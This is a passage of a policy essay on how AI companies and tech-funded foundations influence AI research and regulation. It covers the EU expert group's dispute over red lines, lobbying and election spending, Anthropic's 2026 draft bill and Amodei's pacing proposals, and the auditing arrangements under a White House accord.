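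Most importantly, the company no longer chooses who may study it. The data may still be poor. Under Social Science One, an earlier voluntary scheme, academics waited almost two years for data from Facebook. They had already written several papers when it turned out that nearly half of the users with identified political preferences were missing from the data.

Article 40 covers platforms and search engines and gives no general right to data about AI models. Strauss and colleagues found nothing comparable for AI in 2025. Companies kept the records of what users asked, how models answered and what went wrong, so outsiders could question a chatbot themselves but couldn't see what it had told other people. University partnerships typically required the company's approval before publication.

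### Other funders have preferences too

Governments and foundations also decide which questions get money. In 2026 the foundation Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million for methods of detecting and steering deceptive behaviour in language models, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap*. That call defines the research at least as narrowly as NSF's did. Technology fortunes also fund some of the largest foundations in the field. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, co-founded Schmidt Sciences. A co-founder of Facebook is a main backer of Coefficient Giving, which gave the research group Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026.

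Ochigame had raised this problem in The Intercept in 2019. He reported that Schmidt had received advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund, and that Schmidt had asked the director of the MIT Media Lab about one professor. Benkler's own centre, the Berkman Klein Center, had benefited from similar philanthropy. In 2017 the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and others created a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI, with the centre and the Media Lab as its anchor institutions. Hoffman joined Microsoft's board the same year. Benkler was asking for public money, so these connections don't refute his argument, but they show how hard it is to find a funder with no connection to the industry.

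When the Campaign for Accountability attacked Google's payments to academics, Google objected in turn that Oracle, a competitor, was funding the group. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that by making this objection, Google accepted that a funder's interests can distort research.

Many foundations have less to lose from a bad result than a company does, because they don't sell the product under study. This is less true of the OpenAI Foundation, an example from The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025). It has committed $25 billion to health research and to reducing AI's risks, and its wealth depends on OpenAI. A better safeguard than foundation funding is for researchers to have several funders with different interests and to name them. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists every donation of $70,000 or more, with its date.

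There is much less evidence on foundations than on companies. Strauss and colleagues disclosed their own funding from the Omidyar Network and two other foundations. Gnewuch and colleagues grouped public and non-profit funders together, so their figures cannot show whether foundations steer AI research as critics accuse companies of doing.

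## Companies in policy-making, from the European expert group to the laboratories of 2026

Besides influencing what academics study through funding, a company can help write advice to government by sitting on an official panel. Benkler's example of such a panel was the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the European Commission appointed in June 2018 to draft ethics guidelines and recommend policy.

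### The red lines

About twenty of the group's 52 members worked for companies or trade associations, including Google, IBM, SAP, Airbus and Bosch. Most of the others came from universities, public bodies, and consumer and rights groups. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired the group. Thomas Metzinger, a member, counted only four ethicists.

Metzinger described the drafting in *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019, when the Commission published the guidelines. He and a member from the online retailer Zalando had the job of proposing "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. Metzinger wrote that the chair asked him to remove the word "non-negotiable", and that many industry members then insisted on removing "red lines" too. The published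 guidelines used the phrase "critical concerns" instead, and Metzinger called the result ethics washing.

Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, director general of the technology trade association DigitalEurope, replied that the work had been balanced. She had also sat on the group, so both accounts come from people who took sides in the negotiation. The final wording supports Metzinger's account of what happened. It is less clear that industry alone was responsible, because he also blamed members who simply wanted a more positive document.

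Two months later the same group recommended a ban on the mass scoring of individuals. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, went further and prohibited eight practices:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting vulnerabilities such as age, disability or poverty
- social scoring, whether by public or private bodies
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone
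- collecting facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases
- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation
- live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions

Only one of Metzinger's three examples, social scoring, is on this list. The Act excludes military uses because member states are responsible for national security. It doesn't ban AI that people cannot understand, though it requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk.

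Industry's resistance inside the panel therefore did not keep prohibitions out of the law. It may have delayed them, and in the meantime companies could cite European guidelines that prohibited nothing. But the European Parliament and national governments were free to ignore the experts' wording, and did. This counts against the strongest version of Benkler's warning, that whoever writes the first ethical text largely settles the law. It also suggests that Metzinger's request for prohibitions was reasonable.

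Benkler's proposal to strictly limit industry seats might not have saved the red lines. Companies were already a minority, but the group published a single text that its members supported overall, so any determined bloc could bargain over the wording. A panel could instead hear companies' evidence in public, leave the drafting to members with no financial stake, and publish dissenting opinions.

### What would count as capture

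To find out how companies influence American AI policy, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society. They identified 15 channels of influence in all. The experts most often named these four:

| Channel | Interviews | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer attention towards some problems and away from others, and set default standards and measurements |
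| Advocacy | 13 | Companies and trade associations lobby legislators directly |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies influence research agendas or promote particular researchers, who then influence policymakers |
| Information management | 9 | Companies know more than officials and choose what to release |

Agenda-setting is close to what Benkler called framing. The numbers count how many experts mentioned each channel and don't measure how much influence passes through it. No one from industry was interviewed.

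Like Carpenter and Moss, Wei and colleagues count influence as regulatory capture only if it produces a policy that harms the public interest. The harm can come from a rule's content, if the rule is too weak or keeps out competitors. It can also come from enforcement, if officials make exceptions for particular firms, or from institutions, if an agency lacks the money to do its work.

The experts worried mainly about missing or weak regulation, and about rules that favour some goals at the expense of others. Wei and colleagues point out that most commentators on AI use "capture" to mean the case Stigler described, in which established firms want strict rules because the rules block newcomers. Some of the people making that accusation have commercial interests of their own.

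### Lobbying and election money in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, nearly 60 per cent more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by POGO, a group that monitors the US government. Members of Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI.

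Much more money has gone into elections. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the total at over $180 million ahead of the 2026 midterms. The donors include OpenAI, Anthropic, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. They gave to super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates, and to groups that need not reveal their donors.

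The donors had different aims. Brockman and the investment firm of Andreessen and Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a super PAC that started in 2025 and wants one national framework in place of differing state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal replacement and supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta set up its own super PACs to elect state politicians friendly to the industry.

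Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, an activist quoted by POGO, complained that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. Anthropic's gift shows that he exaggerated, and POGO itself notes that some companies favour more oversight. A single total of $180 million therefore makes the industry look more united than it is. The total still shows how much of the argument takes place between companies, whose spending groups with no product to sell cannot match.

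The Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for limits on political money, argues that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for. This is harder to show than the spending, and much of the group's case about AI rests on what the oil, drug and cryptocurrency industries did before. Congress has not passed the national AI framework that Leading the Future wanted. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that legislation had largely stalled, and that Democrats, many of whom want stronger rules, will control both houses from January. The delay may suit companies that want no rules, but President Trump's own opposition to regulation could explain much of it.

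### Too weak, or too strict for rivals

Critics accuse the laboratories both of weakening rules and of seeking rules that shut out rivals. An example of the first complaint is California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* also criticises Anthropic, which first opposed the bill and then wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company said it was not certain.

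David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI czar, makes the second complaint. In a remark quoted by the Washington Examiner, he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) explains that Sacks is accusing Anthropic of using fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, and so eliminating start-ups and open models (those anyone can download and run).

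In October 2026 Anthropic faced the first complaint over a confidential draft bill it had given to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays the terms Politico obtained. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also override some state laws.

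In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. He thinks the draft might even have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today, and that business interests had won out over safety. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that policymakers had asked what the company's published ideas would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply but considers it a bad sign that Anthropic would offer this text as a starting point.

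Legislators often ask interested parties for draft language, so the request is not suspicious in itself. But the company that writes the first draft also sets the definitions and thresholds that everyone else must argue against. Limits on panel seats would not address this, because no panel was involved. Publicity did more, because safety advocates objected after the leak and Anthropic then said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A rule requiring companies to publish any bill they send to legislators would provide that publicity without relying on leaks.

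### Amodei's November proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a stricter plan six weeks later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, would have to assess risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model's release or even its training. After building a much more capable model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one.

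Axios reported in December that Sacks called this plan regulatory capture too. The easiest way to test his charge is to ask whom each rule would burden most.

The example of audits partly supports him. Erick Erickson, a conservative columnist, points out in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) that an audit is a fixed cost, which a large company can easily afford and a start-up cannot. Amodei, quoted by Kahn, answers that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or cover only the most advanced models. Such exemptions would protect most start-ups, but they would help less with a company that crosses the threshold and is still much poorer than Anthropic.

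Developers of open models have another problem, since they cannot withdraw or monitor a model once people have downloaded it. Amodei says he wants to leave room for these developers while dealing with the particular risks of open models. Whether he would do so depends on details that a list of principles does not settle.

The waiting period is harder to explain as an attack on small rivals, because it applies to companies with much stronger new models and competitors below the frontier could use the time to catch up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. His group's estimates are very uncertain, but a delay of that size would cost the leading companies money.

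A mandatory slowdown could also protect the leading laboratories from each other. If all of them must slow down, none has to fear that a rival will overtake it, and all can spend less on competing. Sacks made this objection to Amodei's first essay on the subject, in September, accusing the laboratories of wanting to suspend antitrust law and form a cartel. Amodei had asked the government to mediate talks on pace "for antitrust reasons". Setting the limits by law, with officials deciding how long they last, would partly answer the objection, because companies could not then fix the pace in private.

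Erickson had also complained that the September essay did not mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic more as its products did more harm. In November Amodei wrote that regulation should not weaken liability, and that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this passage and Amodei's view that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for either. The October draft's limits on state laws were more self-serving, so the November essay may partly be a response to critics.

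Amodei's stated reason for slowing down is that AI has been advancing extremely fast since about the summer of 2026, and work on preventing its risks needs time to catch up. He also warns that commercial competition can make the risks worse. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the companies want to "cement their market position", but gives no evidence. The companies could have both motives. With Democrats about to take over Congress, a company that expected regulation anyway would have good reason to propose rules it could accept.

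Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period and delaying a large training run by six weeks, before any law requires it to. Lifland considers the waiting period useful, but estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These steps are modest evidence that the company is sincere. Lifland also supports Amodei's proposals on risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators, but he finds the plan too lenient and wants a much longer slowdown. His criticism does not fit well with Sacks's picture of strict rules meant to crush competitors.

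Sacks cannot yet be right that capture, as Wei and colleagues define it, has happened, because Congress has not enacted the proposals. He may still be right about where they would lead. Kahn compares AI rules with food safety law, which is easier for large restaurant chains to follow, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. This comparison understates the risk, because opening a restaurant costs very little next to training a frontier model, so losing even one competitor would matter far more in AI.

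Timothy Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that industry has no need to capture the regulations because, as their father, it already has "custody". This describes Anthropic's draft bill well, and it is closer than Sacks's charge to Benkler's worry about who frames the problem. But the companies are not the only ones proposing rules. Obernolte and Trahan have their own bill, and Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced one to create a cabinet-level agency for AI. A rule is also not bad just because a company proposed it, so someone still has to compare Anthropic's text with the alternatives.

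### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary but "morally binding", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, and its four promised layers of control include internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

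In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

This order of events gives the companies an advantage. An auditor hired before the standards exist has to agree with the client on what to examine, much as pymetrics set the scope of the audit it paid for. It is unclear who will draft the standards. Company engineers will have to contribute, because they know which controls are workable, but Benkler's argument implies that a public body should make the decisions and publish the advice it receives.

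The companies are to hire the auditors, which normally means choosing and paying them. Anthropic's draft bill dealt with the same conflict of interest by requiring evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and forbidding payment that depended on their findings. Such a rule stops a company from buying a particular result, but an auditor could still go easy on a client in the hope of being hired again.

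Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment for *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues had auditors assigned at random to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and checked a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they visited cut their pollution. AI companies could pay into a similar fund and let a public agency assign the auditors, though judging an AI model is harder than measuring pollution.

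Ties other than payment can also compromise an auditor. Amodei had suggested METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as the kind of group that should work inside the laboratories. Sacks replied that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". In support, Erickson notes in a column in The Alpena News that two Anthropic investors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, are major funders of the AI safety movement. (Tallinn had also been a member of the European expert group.) Neither critic shows that METR softened a finding, but their objection is a good reason to make evaluators disclose their funders and past employers, and to use more than one organisation.

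An audit's value also depends on who reads it. A board can use a confidential report to fix problems, but nobody outside the company can check whether it did. Anthropic's draft would have required evaluators who found an imminent danger of the kinds listed in the bill to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Amodei's November plan would also make companies disclose serious incidents publicly. The data access Benkler wanted would let independent researchers ask questions that neither the company nor its auditor had thought to put in the contract.
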